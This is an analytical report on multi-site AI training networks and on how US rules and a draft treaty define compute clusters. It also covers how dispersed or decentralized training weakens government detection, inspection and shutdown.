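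Khalilov and colleagues also studied erasure coding, in which the sender adds packets that the receiver can use to reconstruct missing data. They modeled a 400 Gb/s link over 3,750 km that lost one packet in 100,000. Erasure coding was faster for most message sizes because the receiver didn't have to wait for lost packets to be resent. Selective repeat was faster for messages above 32 GiB because the sender could resend packets while the rest of the message was still going out, whereas erasure coding's extra packets only took up bandwidth. The model assumes a round trip of 25 milliseconds, based on the speed of light in a vacuum. The round trip would take about 37.5 milliseconds in ordinary fiber, so resending would add even more delay.

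Current adapters have their recovery method built into the chip, and a new chip takes three to four years to develop. Khalilov and colleagues therefore moved the choice of method into software that runs on an existing NVIDIA adapter.

### Deep buffers or pacing by distance

Switch makers disagree about how to handle bursts on these links. Broadcom and Cisco sell deep-buffer switches, which can hold far more data than ordinary switches. Broadcom builds these buffers from high-bandwidth memory, the type that accelerators use. NVIDIA uses switches with small buffers and has senders adjust their speed to the distance.

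According to All About Circuits, Broadcom says its buffers absorb congestion at the edge of a site, so pause signals do not spread into the data centers. Its claim that RoCE "must be lossless, otherwise it doesn't work" is an overstatement. Khalilov and colleagues note that current RDMA adapters can operate on networks that lose packets, and Scazzariello and colleagues report that links between data centers already work this way.

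Cisco makes a stronger case, based on equipment failures. It accepts that good congestion control keeps queues short in normal operation, but argues that traffic shifts suddenly during an outage. If one of eight full 800 Gb/s links between sites 1,000 km apart breaks, the traffic exceeds the remaining capacity by 100 GB per second. Senders that slow down only when the receivers report congestion take 10 milliseconds to react, so the switches have to store or drop about 1 GB.

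NVIDIA objects that deep buffers add delay, and that they fill and drain unpredictably. Irregular delays are especially harmful in synchronous training. NVIDIA's alternative checks whether two devices are in the same data center when they connect, then adjusts the sending rate and choice of paths accordingly. The same switches can work inside a site or between sites, so an operator can move capacity between the two uses.

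Cisco's Rakesh Chopra disputes that deep buffers harm AI performance. In Fierce Network's *Cisco has its own take on how to ‘scale across’*, he says operators need both congestion control and deep buffers. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a full 500 MB queue drains in 10 milliseconds at 400 Gb/s. That is the round-trip time over 1,000 km, and replacing a dropped packet takes at least that long, so holding a packet in a deep buffer is no slower than dropping and replacing it. NVIDIA's objection is stronger if queues fill often, because every packet that arrives later also has to wait.

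If congestion occurs at the sending site, a switch could in principle warn the senders within microseconds, and careful pacing could then replace most of the buffer. A warning from the receiving site takes longer because it has to travel back over the long link.

Scazzariello and colleagues simulated congestion at the receiving site. A 250 MB transfer from a site 5 milliseconds away arrived while eight local GPUs were exchanging 4 GB. The local traffic had priority, the switch's buffer overflowed after filling to more than 20 MB, and about 91 percent of the remote transfer was lost. The transfer took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8. The gaps in the local traffic were far too short for a distant sender to time its data to fit them.

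Three of the paper's authors work at NVIDIA, yet the paper describes deep buffering as the only existing mechanism that directly absorbs such bursts. It criticizes deep buffers mainly for their cost, power use and fixed size. It proposes holding overflowing packets in spare memory in servers or network adapters at the receiving site, then returning them to the switch once the burst is over. In simulations, this shortened parts of a training step by up to 14 percent and whole steps by up to about 5 percent. The abstract gives 14 percent for whole steps, which seems to be a mistake.

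*MatchRDMA* (2026) proposes a third approach, which divides a long connection into segments and matches sending rates at the optical transport equipment. In simulations with links of 1 to 1,000 km, it delivered up to 20 times the throughput of a conventional congestion-control method and reduced peak buffer use by up to 62.7 percent. These are the best results in a comparison with an older method, and no test on real long-distance equipment supports them yet.

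### Meta's tests over 500 km of fiber

The best evidence from outside the switch makers comes from Meta. Li and colleagues connected separate clusters of H100s with up to 500 km of spooled fiber. The time for direct transfers between two GPUs and for all-reduces among 16 GPUs generally grew linearly with distance. The exception was a 2 GB all-reduce, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km.

Distance slows large messages proportionally less than small ones. On a 400 Gb/s link, an 8 MB message takes 0.16 milliseconds to send and another 2.5 milliseconds to travel 500 km, for an effective speed of about 3 GB/s. By the same calculation, a 256 MB message reaches 34 GB/s and a 2 GB message 47 GB/s, close to the link's maximum of 50 GB/s. Developers can therefore make better use of a long link by combining small messages into larger ones.

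Li and colleagues also report that packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as within a building. They do not publish the underlying rates, so it is unclear how serious this is. To estimate the effect of loss, they simulated a large training run with go-back-N retransmission and a fixed loss rate of 0.02 percent. Raising the link delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond lengthened each step by 30 percent with a data-parallel split and 93 percent with a pipeline split. Without loss, the increases were 7 and 10 percent. They suggest considering erasure coding or duplicate packets for links longer than about 20 km.

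Distance also changed which method of load balancing worked best. At a simulated delay of 50 microseconds, packet spraying, which sends the packets of one stream over many paths, was faster than choosing one path per stream. At 1 millisecond, spraying was 0.10 to 11.44 percent slower if each pair of GPUs used at most four connections.

A network adapter has to keep track of every sprayed packet until it arrives, and it can track only a limited number. NVIDIA's ConnectX-6 can track 512 packets per connection, or about 2 MB. Li and colleagues calculate that this limits a connection to 16 Gb/s at a delay of 1 millisecond. The limit would be 8 Gb/s if the adapter had to wait for a confirmation to come back. Using more connections would solve the problem but take up memory in adapters and switches. ConnectX-6 is two generations older than the ConnectX-8 adapters in NVIDIA's product for links between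 sites, so the result may not apply to current hardware.

Congestion control made little difference in the simulations. Li and colleagues tested DCQCN, a common method in which switches mark packets when queues grow and senders then slow down. On a heavily oversubscribed network, turning it off made training 0.89 percent faster at a delay of 100 microseconds and 1.52 percent faster at 1 millisecond. Each simulation ran only one job, and several jobs sharing a network would probably cause more congestion. The simulations also left out NVIDIA's distance-aware method, which is meant to correct DCQCN's weakness over long links.

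Meta turns DCQCN off in its production runs across neighboring buildings. It uses deep-buffer switches in the upper tiers, and its communication software lets the receiver control how fast data arrives. Switches mark fewer than 0.01 percent of the packets between buildings for congestion. This setup is close to Chopra's recommendation to combine pacing with deep buffers, but it is weaker evidence that the buffers are necessary, because Meta has not published a comparison with small-buffer switches on the same links.

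### Products for links between sites

Three companies announced competing products within a few months in 2025.

| Product | Capacity | Buffers | Distance, according to the maker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Spectrum-XGS | Same switches as inside the data center | Small | Over 500 m; published test at 10 km | CoreWeave is the first major customer |
| Broadcom Jericho4 | Ports of 3.2 Tb/s | Deep, size not published | Over 100 km without loss | In Broadcom's range in March 2026 |
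| Cisco 8223, with the P200 chip | 51.2 Tb/s, as 64 ports of 800 Gb/s | Deep | Up to 1,000 km with suitable optics | P200 systems in production at Microsoft and Alibaba |

NVIDIA claims that Spectrum-XGS gives up to 1.9 times the all-reduce bandwidth of "off-the-shelf Ethernet". NVIDIA ran the test itself and does not identify the equipment it used for comparison. The sites were 10 km apart, where an 800 Gb/s port has only 10 MB in flight, so the result is weak evidence of performance over hundreds of kilometers. AI News noted at the time that NVIDIA had published few technical details.

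Jericho4 combines four 800 Gb/s links into one 3.2 Tb/s port. A single data stream can then use the whole port, which Broadcom (2025) claims raises utilization by up to 70 percent. The company advertises up to 36,000 such ports in a single system. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4* describes that system as a network of 4,500 switches, which works out to eight ports each. Buffering one round trip of data for all eight ports would take 3.2 GB of memory at 100 km and 32 GB at 1,000 km. A buyer would need to know the buffer size to tell how far beyond 100 km the promised lossless transport is possible.

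Cisco's 8223 router is three rack units high, a little over 13 cm. For larger sites, Cisco also sells the P200 in a modular chassis with up to 518.4 Tb/s. Data between sites leaves the operator's premises, so both Cisco and Broadcom build in MACsec, which encrypts each link at full speed.

These were still the companies' main products for links between sites in 2026. Broadcom (2026) listed Jericho4 for that purpose in March, and Cisco listed the P200 for it in October, when it announced the two production deployments. Microsoft described its use as cloud and "high-performance services", and Alibaba uses the chip in its backbone network. Neither company mentioned a training run across sites in these statements. NVIDIA introduced a new switch, Spectrum-6, in July, according to *Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories* (Hsiao, 2026). Spectrum-XGS will probably move to this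 generation too, since it uses the same switches inside and between sites.

The choice between the two designs may depend on the route. Cisco itself says the need for deep buffers depends entirely on distance and oversubscription. A campus link with plenty of capacity may not need them, while an oversubscribed link between regions probably does. An analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro told Fierce Network she expects the market to split.

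### Optics and fiber

Within a campus, ordinary optical transceivers are enough. They encode data in the brightness of the light and typically reach 500 meters to 10 km. Over longer distances, the light fades and parts of the signal travel at slightly different speeds, which blurs it. Longer links therefore use coherent transceivers, which also encode data in the phase and polarization of the light and have a processor in the receiver that corrects much of the distortion. These transceivers once filled a separate box but now plug into a switch or router.

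| Technology | Reach | Capacity | State of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pluggable transceivers | 500 m to 10 km | 800 Gb/s per port | Standard |
| Coherent pluggable transceivers | Up to 1,000 km on amplified fiber | 800 Gb/s per wavelength | On sale |
| Unamplified routes using two wavelength bands | One span, within a region | Twice that of one band | New equipment, developed with cloud companies |
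| Routes with dense amplifier sites | Between regions | Hundreds of fiber pairs | New equipment |
| Hollow-core fiber | Potentially longer spans | Potentially more wavelengths | Under evaluation at Microsoft |

One fiber can carry many coherent signals at once if each uses a different wavelength, a technique called wavelength-division multiplexing. Most systems use a range of wavelengths called the C band. Brodie Gage of Ciena, an optical equipment maker, says adding the neighboring L band doubles the number of connections per fiber.

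If each of two bands holds 32 channels of 800 Gb/s, a pair of fibers (one for each direction) carries 51.2 Tb/s. Meta's lower figure for a link between two of its regions is 16 Pb/s, which would need 20,000 channels and about 313 fiber pairs. At each end, 313 Cisco 8223 routers would provide enough ports for the long-distance side alone, and connecting them to the site would take the same number of ports again. Gage likewise describes customers who install tens of thousands of connections at once and routes with hundreds of fiber pairs.

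Fiber typically loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer, so about 1 percent of the light is left after 100 km. Long routes therefore need amplifiers every 80 to 100 km, each in a building with its own power supply. For links within a region, Ciena's customers asked it to avoid these sites "at all costs", because finding land and power for them takes time. Ciena extends the reach of a single span with Raman amplification, which sends extra laser light into the fiber to strengthen the signal along the way.

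Routes between regions need amplifier sites. A traditional amplifier chassis serves one fiber pair, so hundreds of pairs would fill many racks at every site. Ciena says its new equipment fits about ten times as many pairs into the same space. Gage is promoting Ciena's products, but the space problem follows from the number of fibers.

Companies can connect sites by renting capacity on a carrier's network, laying their own cables, or leasing dark fiber, which is fiber already in the ground with no equipment attached. A company that leases dark fiber installs its own transceivers and amplifiers and does not share switches with other customers, so it avoids the kind of congestion that Khalilov and colleagues suspected on the Swiss link. However, the leases and equipment orders leave records that could reveal the connection.

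Private fiber can still break. In a talk reported by Converge Digest, Microsoft's Yawei Yin showed cables damaged by bullets, arrows, rodents, excavators and landslides. He said long-distance fiber falls far short of 99.999 percent availability, which would allow about five minutes of downtime a year. Such failures support Cisco's premise that switches between sites must cope with sudden shifts in traffic. Ciena's system can move traffic to a backup path, but only if the operator has a second route. Yin also said that sending data over long distances can take orders of magnitude more energy than sending it over the shortest optical links inside AI systems.

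Hollow-core fiber would ease some of these limits. Light travels through it mostly in air, at about 3.3 microseconds per kilometer, so the round trip over 1,000 km falls from 10 to 6.7 milliseconds. Yin said it also loses less light and carries a wider range of wavelengths, and he listed it among the technologies Microsoft is evaluating. Saving 3 milliseconds hardly matters for synchronous training with steps of several seconds. The larger benefits would be fewer amplifier sites, more capacity per fiber and a third less data in flight for switches to store or resend.

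## How laws and treaty proposals define a cluster

Suppose a company has two campuses 100 km apart, each with 60,000 H100s. Each campus can perform about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, and together they can perform about 1.2 × 10^20. Three American texts set a threshold at 10^20 operations per second, so their rules would apply if the campuses counted as one cluster but not if they counted as two.

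Some laws and treaty proposals apply to a set of connected machines once their combined computing power reaches a threshold. Their drafters have to decide which machines to count together. Existing definitions combine up to four criteria: where the machines are, how fast their links are, how much they can compute, and who owns or operates them.

### Five definitions

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce wrote another definition, the order (Federal Register, 2023) applied to a set of machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", "transitively connected by data ...", and able to perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Two machines count as transitively connected if a chain of other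 machines links them.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting version (Federal Register, 2024). The regulatory text raises the link speed to 300 Gbit/s and has no co-location condition. The bureau does not explain the omission. Its introduction to the rule also omits the words "data center" and refers only to "networking". Companies would have had to report every quarter on clusters they had or planned to acquire within six months. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds.

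President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed the rule's main purpose. A later order required agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked one, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US statutes and their notes. It is unclear whether the department formally withdrew the proposal. The bureau's power to demand the information comes from the Defense Production Act, so a future administration could revive the proposal without a new act of Congress as long as that law remains in force.

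California's SB 1047 kept the order's figures of 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second but also left out co-location (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024).

The strictest definition comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Their draft treaty covers any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

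Researchers without legal powers face the same problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 systems. It counts the accelerators on one "contiguous campus" as a system if they have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time.

| Text | Place | Links | Computing power | Who is responsible | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
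| Executive Order 14110 | One data center | Over 100 Gb/s | 10^20 operations per second | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department rule | No condition | Over 300 Gb/s | Over 10^20 | US persons who acquire, develop or come to possess it | Proposed in September 2024 |
| SB 1047 | No condition | Over 100 Gb/s | At least 10^20 | Whoever operates it | Vetoed in September 2024 |
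| Scher and colleagues | Same place, or either link test | Over 25 Gb/s in total, or shared workloads | Over 16 H100s | The government of the country where it is | Proposal |
| Pilz and colleagues | One campus | High bandwidth, no figure | 1% of the leading system | Nobody | Research dataset |

### From operations per second to accelerators

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 of them. Pilz and colleagues list the Colossus data center at 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second with 200,000 chips, which is consistent with this estimate.

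The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold depends on how their speed is measured. Neither the executive order nor SB 1047 specifies a precision. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so about 50,000 of them would reach the threshold. NVIDIA also advertises speeds with sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the peak speed again. Counting it would lower the number to about 25,000. The Commerce rule excludes sparsity but does not settle the precision. Scher and colleagues multiply operations per second by the number of bits, so an H100 gets the same score at either precision.

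Clusters built from newer chips need far fewer of them to reach the threshold. Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run at 23 sites implies a peak of about 5 × 10^15 operations per second per GPU, presumably at 8-bit precision. At that speed, about 19,000 GPUs perform 10^20 operations per second and need about 52 MW of power.

A fixed threshold therefore covers more sites every year. In March 2025, the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second was half the performance of the leading system. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues measured continue, it will be 0.5 percent of the leading system's performance in 2030. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions regularly, whereas the dataset's 1 percent rule adjusts automatically. In March 2025, that rule required about 2,000 H100s, one-fiftieth of the legal threshold.

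### What counts as one place

The executive order does not define "a single datacenter". As the first section described, companies differ on how far apart buildings can be and still count as one data center. Meta's Prometheus, which is spread along a business park, could count as one or several.

Pilz and colleagues considered four options for how far a single system in their dataset could extend: one building, one campus, a fixed distance such as two or five miles, or any distance. A one-building limit would have missed systems that span a campus. They rejected a fixed distance because they did not know most systems' exact locations. With no distance limit, they would have needed to know how each system's network was built and how it connected to others, which companies almost never publish.

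They settled on a campus, which worked for most entries. In one appendix they count 28 entries that do or may span several campuses, but in another they say they excluded 36 for that reason. They also acknowledge that the dataset does not show which systems worked together on one training run.

A regulator could ask operators for the network diagrams that these researchers lacked, so their practical objection to defining a cluster without a distance limit is weaker for a law than for a dataset.

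### Whether a long-haul link is "data center networking"

The Commerce rule and SB 1047 have no location condition, so their reach depends on the phrase "data center networking", which neither text defines. Read narrowly, the phrase covers only the network inside a data center, since engineers usually call a fiber link between two cities a wide-area network or data center interconnect. Read broadly, it covers any network that lets accelerators in different data centers work together.

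The history of the wording favors the broad reading. The executive order contained this phrase and also required the cluster to be in a single data center. If the phrase meant only the network inside one building, that requirement would have added nothing, and lawyers generally assume that each condition in a text has some effect. The Commerce Department then dropped the requirement and kept the phrase. Networks within and between sites also no longer use clearly different equipment, since NVIDIA uses the same switches for both.

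The broad reading has no obvious limit. Large cloud companies connect nearly all their data centers at more than 300 Gb/s, and they exchange traffic with one another over fast links. Because the connection can be transitive, a single cluster could include all of one company's data centers and even those of a competitor, which the bureau is very unlikely to have intended.

The broad reading seems better for a private link that lets one company run a job on two campuses, while the narrow reading seems better for an ordinary connection between two companies' networks. The text would be clearer if it specified the purpose of the link, as Scher and colleagues' third test does.

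### Speed per port or in total

The same three American texts do not specify whether one port, one accelerator's share of the network, or all the links together must exceed 100 or 300 Gbit/s. The table shows how much the choice matters. Its last two rows assume the two campuses with 120,000 H100s in total, the batch of 10 million tokens used in earlier sections, and links that run at the average rate the training needs.

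| Connection | One port | Per accelerator | All links together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, one network plane | 400 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | 40 Pb/s |
| 100,000 GPUs, eight planes | 100 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s | 80 Pb/s |
| Two campuses, synchronous training | 800 Gb/s | 0.1 Gb/s | 13 Tb/s |
| Two campuses, low-communication training | 100 Gb/s or less | Under 0.001 Gb/s | 32 Gb/s |

If bandwidth is counted per port, a multi-plane network can fall outside these definitions even when each GPU's total bandwidth is well above the threshold. In the eight-plane clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe, every link runs at exactly 100 Gb/s, which is not "over" 100, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 800 Gb/s each would fall outside both the order and SB 1047. The four-plane version, with 200 Gb/s ports, would exceed their threshold but not the Commerce rule's threshold of 300 Gb/s. The drafters probably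 had in mind the single 400 Gb/s port of an H100 and did not foresee that engineers would divide it.

Counting bandwidth per accelerator covers multi-plane clusters but excludes every long link, because 120,000 GPUs share the 13 Tb/s between the campuses. Counting all links together covers both. Scher and colleagues count this way, and they chose a threshold of 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers.

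In the last row, the campuses exchange updates every 100 steps and send each value in 4 bits. They need only 32 Gb/s, which is below 100 Gb/s however that limit is interpreted. This method has not yet been proven to work for the largest models. If it does, a speed test set at 100 Gb/s will no longer identify which machines can train together.

An operator could also build a cluster with slow links, stay outside the definition, and install faster links shortly before a training run. Pilz and colleagues include systems with weak networks in their dataset because upgrading the network usually costs only about 10 to 20 percent as much as the whole system. The Commerce rule would partly prevent this workaround because it also covers plans for the next six months.

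### Owners, operators and customers

The executive order and the Commerce rule apply to whoever possesses the hardware. A cloud company that owns 120,000 H100s clearly does. A customer who rents them for three months may not, although the customer decides what to train on them.

The Commerce rule covers American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A US company's own campus abroad would therefore count, but one that belongs to its foreign subsidiary might not, because a subsidiary is a separate legal entity rather than a branch. A company could also place two domestic campuses under different subsidiaries, and the rule does not state whether related companies' clusters count together.

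Under SB 1047, when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to check the customer's identity and purpose, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the work down. Courts would also have had to disregard corporate structures that affiliated companies had set up to unreasonably avoid liability. That provision concerned penalties, not the definition of a cluster, but it would have made splitting a cluster among subsidiaries less attractive.

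### Four test cases

Applying each definition to the same hardware shows how they differ. The example used here is two places with 60,000 H100s each, which reach 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision only when counted together. Each place alone would exceed Scher and colleagues' much lower threshold, so the example for their definition has 16 H100s in each place, which is exactly the limit.

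- In the first case, the two places are halls in separate buildings on one campus, joined by 400 Gb/s ports.
- In the second, they are campuses 100 km apart that train one model in step, over a private link made of 800 Gb/s channels.
- The third case has the same campuses and the same link, but each campus trains its own model.
- In the fourth, one customer rents from two competing clouds and uses low-communication training over a 50 Gb/s connection.

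The table shows whether the two places count as one cluster.

| Definition | Two halls, one campus | Two campuses, one job | Two campuses, separate jobs | Two clouds, one customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Probably | No | No | No |
| Commerce Department rule | Yes | On the broad reading | On the broad reading | Probably not |
| SB 1047 | Yes | On the broad reading | On the broad reading | Probably not |
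| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pilz and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |

All five definitions classify the campuses the same way whether they run one shared job or separate jobs, because the definitions depend on what the machines could do together, not on what they are doing. That is sensible for a reporting rule, since an operator can switch from separate jobs to a shared one in a day. But it means a company with linked campuses has to report them as one cluster even if it never uses them that way. If the link were slower than 25 Gb/s, Scher and colleagues' definition would count the campuses as one cluster only while they shared a job.

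The training run across two clouds is the hardest case for the American texts. The link between the clouds is too slow to meet their definitions of a cluster, no single company possesses both halves, and the customer may possess neither. Under the executive order and the Commerce rule, each cloud would have to report its own cluster if it exceeded 10^20 operations per second, as those of the largest providers do. The government would then know about both clusters, but not that they were used together for one training run.

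Under the draft treaty, the two halves form one cluster because they work together, but it is less clear who has to act. Each government is responsible for the clusters in its jurisdiction. If the two clouds were in different countries, each government would see 16 chips, which is within the limit.

Splitting hardware to stay below a threshold, known as compute structuring, would be much harder for a frontier developer than the 60,000-GPU example suggests. Each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design has at least 300 MW, enough to power about 110,000 GPUs. That many GPUs exceed the 10^20 threshold more than five times over, so every site would count even under the executive order. To avoid reporting, a developer would have to spread the same 3.7 million GPUs over nearly 200 sites. For runs of that size, reports based on a definition limited to one data center would still show where the hardware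 is, but not which sites work together.

### Registering every cluster above 16 H100s

Besides defining a covered cluster, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require each government to move all such clusters into declared facilities within 120 days. By the same deadline, each government would have to submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, as well as the links between them. Governments would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

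Including links matters for training across several sites, because a list of chips by location would not show which facilities can work together. The draft also forbids governments to split up or hide clusters to keep them below the limit. Owners of smaller sets of chips could keep them in undeclared locations, but could not network them into a larger cluster or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring.

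The limit of 16 is based on training time. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

Eight such sets could do in three months the work that would take one set two years, if communication and averaging didn't slow the training. Their GPUs would cost about $4 million. The definition therefore needs its test for shared workloads, since each set alone would be legal and the links between them could be slow.

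The limit on total memory, 1,280 GB, has the same purpose. Low-communication training usually needs a complete copy of the model at each site. Training takes four to ten times as much memory as the parameters alone, so 1,280 GB is enough for a model of roughly 64 to 160 billion parameters. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP would train a model with about 91 billion parameters. The memory limit therefore starts to restrict training at about the model size that the treaty is meant to prevent. Developers could get around it by training a smaller model on more text, or by keeping some of the data in the servers' ordinary memory, which the definition does not count.

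A lower limit would make structuring even harder, but officials would have to find many more small sets of chips. Scher and colleagues mention possibly revising the limit to 8 H100s. They also suggest introducing the rule in stages, starting with data centers with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days. They present all their figures as best guesses that need further study.

### Tests based on electricity

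Some newer American rules use power rather than network links as their criterion. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. That much power would supply about 67,000 H100s at the 1.5 kW per chip implied by Pilz and colleagues' figures for Colossus, or about 37,000 of the newer GPUs in Epoch AI's study.

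This threshold gives companies the opposite incentive. Projects above it can qualify for loans, grants and tax incentives, so a developer with two 60 MW campuses would like them to count as one. The wording refers to a single facility, which suggests they would count separately. However, officials can select other projects for support, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a fact sheet on the order.

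In 2026, California's legislature passed SB 886, which requires the state's utility regulator to set an electricity rate specifically for data centers (KTVU, *California lawmakers pass slew of data center bills*). The rate is meant to keep other customers from paying for the data centers' power, so it doesn't matter how the accelerators inside connect to one another.

### Training thresholds

A training threshold depends on the total computation used to train a model, wherever it took place. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The law, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An analysis by the California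 State Assembly puts the revenue threshold for a large developer at $500 million.

| Threshold | Used in | Time on 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty, approval required | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty, ban | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53; also the executive order, the Commerce rule and SB 1047 | 29 days |

In every test case where two places share one job, the developer's duties under a training threshold would be the same as for a run in one building, regardless of the speed of the link or who owns the hardware. The two campuses would reach 10^26 FLOP in 24 days, and so would the two clouds if low-communication training were as efficient as ordinary training.

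The two types of threshold also cover different companies. A developer with 20,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months, despite being far below the cluster threshold. A cloud company with 200,000 H100s is far above the cluster threshold but may never train a large model. A cluster threshold applies before a run starts, and a government can use it to learn where the hardware is. Under a training threshold, the government doesn't learn the hardware's location and relies on the developer to add up the computation and report it.

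One part of the executive order directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. Until the department set its own conditions, this covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second in a single data center. A foreign customer who used 60,000 H100s in each of two data centers could exceed 10^26 FLOP without meeting the cluster condition, if neither data center held a larger cluster. The order's separate rule for developers had no cluster condition, so an American company training the same model would have had to report it.

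Training thresholds also need a rule for which computation to add up. In reinforcement learning, sites far from the trainer can do much of the computation by generating answers, without computing any gradients. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and include reinforcement learning, which suggests that generating answers counts. Their draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on a finished model, but the definition leaves unclear whether ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model count separately or together. The EU avoids this ambiguity by counting cumulative computation.

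## What oversight loses when the hardware is dispersed

A training threshold applies to a run wherever it takes place, but a government still has to find out that the run exists, who is responsible for it and how to stop it. This is easier when the run takes place at a single large site, which has conspicuous buildings, a large power supply and a known operator. Inspectors can visit the site, and someone can switch it off.

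*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading a training run. In distributed training, one organization coordinates work across several distant sites. In decentralized training, many contributors supply the hardware and no central organization is in charge. The paper raises four concerns: compute structuring, the proliferation of powerful models to more people, runs that are harder to detect, and runs that are harder to shut down.

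A distributed run can use either a company's own campuses or hardware that a customer rents from several clouds, and the difference matters a great deal for oversight.

| What a single site offers | One firm, several large campuses | One customer, several clouds | Many small participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible buildings and power | Yes, at every campus | Yes, but they do not reveal the customer | No |
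| A known operator | Yes | Each cloud knows only its own share | Sometimes |
| A place to inspect | Yes, several | Mainly the clouds' records | Many scattered addresses |
| A place to switch off | The firm's management | Every cloud involved | None if fully decentralized |

### Buildings and electricity

Outsiders can already follow the construction of a large campus. Epoch AI, for example, estimated the power of Meta's Prometheus cluster from satellite data. Utilities meter a campus's electricity, and infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data center. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods of oversight by technical readiness and considers rough power monitoring usable now. However, power monitoring at this level cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published estimate of how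 many false alarms it would cause.

Large campuses remain visible even when a firm splits a training run among them. Each site in Epoch AI's 23-site design would have at least 300 MW, enough for about 240,000 households by Kryś and colleagues' conversion. An observer would see 23 large data centers but could not tell from the buildings that they were training the same model.

Observing a data center reveals less about a cloud customer, because the building's power use combines the work of many customers. Small participants in a distributed run are barely detectable. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which would draw about 22 kW at the 2.7 kW per GPU that Epoch AI assumes for similar chips. That is about as much power as 17 households use.

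### Operators and inspections

A firm that trains on its own campuses is easy to identify. Each cloud provider knows who rents its hardware, but not what the same customer rents elsewhere. In a decentralized run, people may be able to join without anyone's approval. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, but its organizers published their names, so a government would have known whom to ask. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training system was fully decentralized as of mid-2025.

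Inspectors at a campus can count the accelerators and examine the operator's records. Ansari rates such visits as usable now, though they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors learn less from one visit if the firm uses a pipeline split, because each campus then holds only some of the model's layers. If the campuses are in different countries, no single government can inspect them all without the others' consent.

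For a training run on rented GPUs, records matter more than the machines, which another customer may be using by the time inspectors arrive. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), clouds already record the hardware each customer requests, how long they use it, and its power and network use. To inspect small participants, inspectors would first have to find their addresses.

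### Stopping a run and controlling the model

Closing one of several campuses may not stop a training run. Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs continued after losing one of its 12 copies of the model, and training with Decoupled DiLoCo can continue with a single group of accelerators. Engineers designed these systems to survive breakdowns, but the same design would also keep a run going if officials closed a site. A government would have to order the company itself to stop, which should work as long as the company obeys the law.

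Cloud providers can suspend a customer's account, and Ansari notes that they routinely do. To stop a training run spread across several providers, all of them would have to act, possibly under different countries' laws.

Governments lose the most control when a training run is fully decentralized. If participants leave, the network can reorganize itself and continue, and there is no central organization to give an order to. Kryś and colleagues extend this concern to finished models. Nobody can recall a model whose parameters are public, but running it at scale still takes expensive hardware, usually in clusters that a government can reach. A decentralized network for running models could remove that point of control too.

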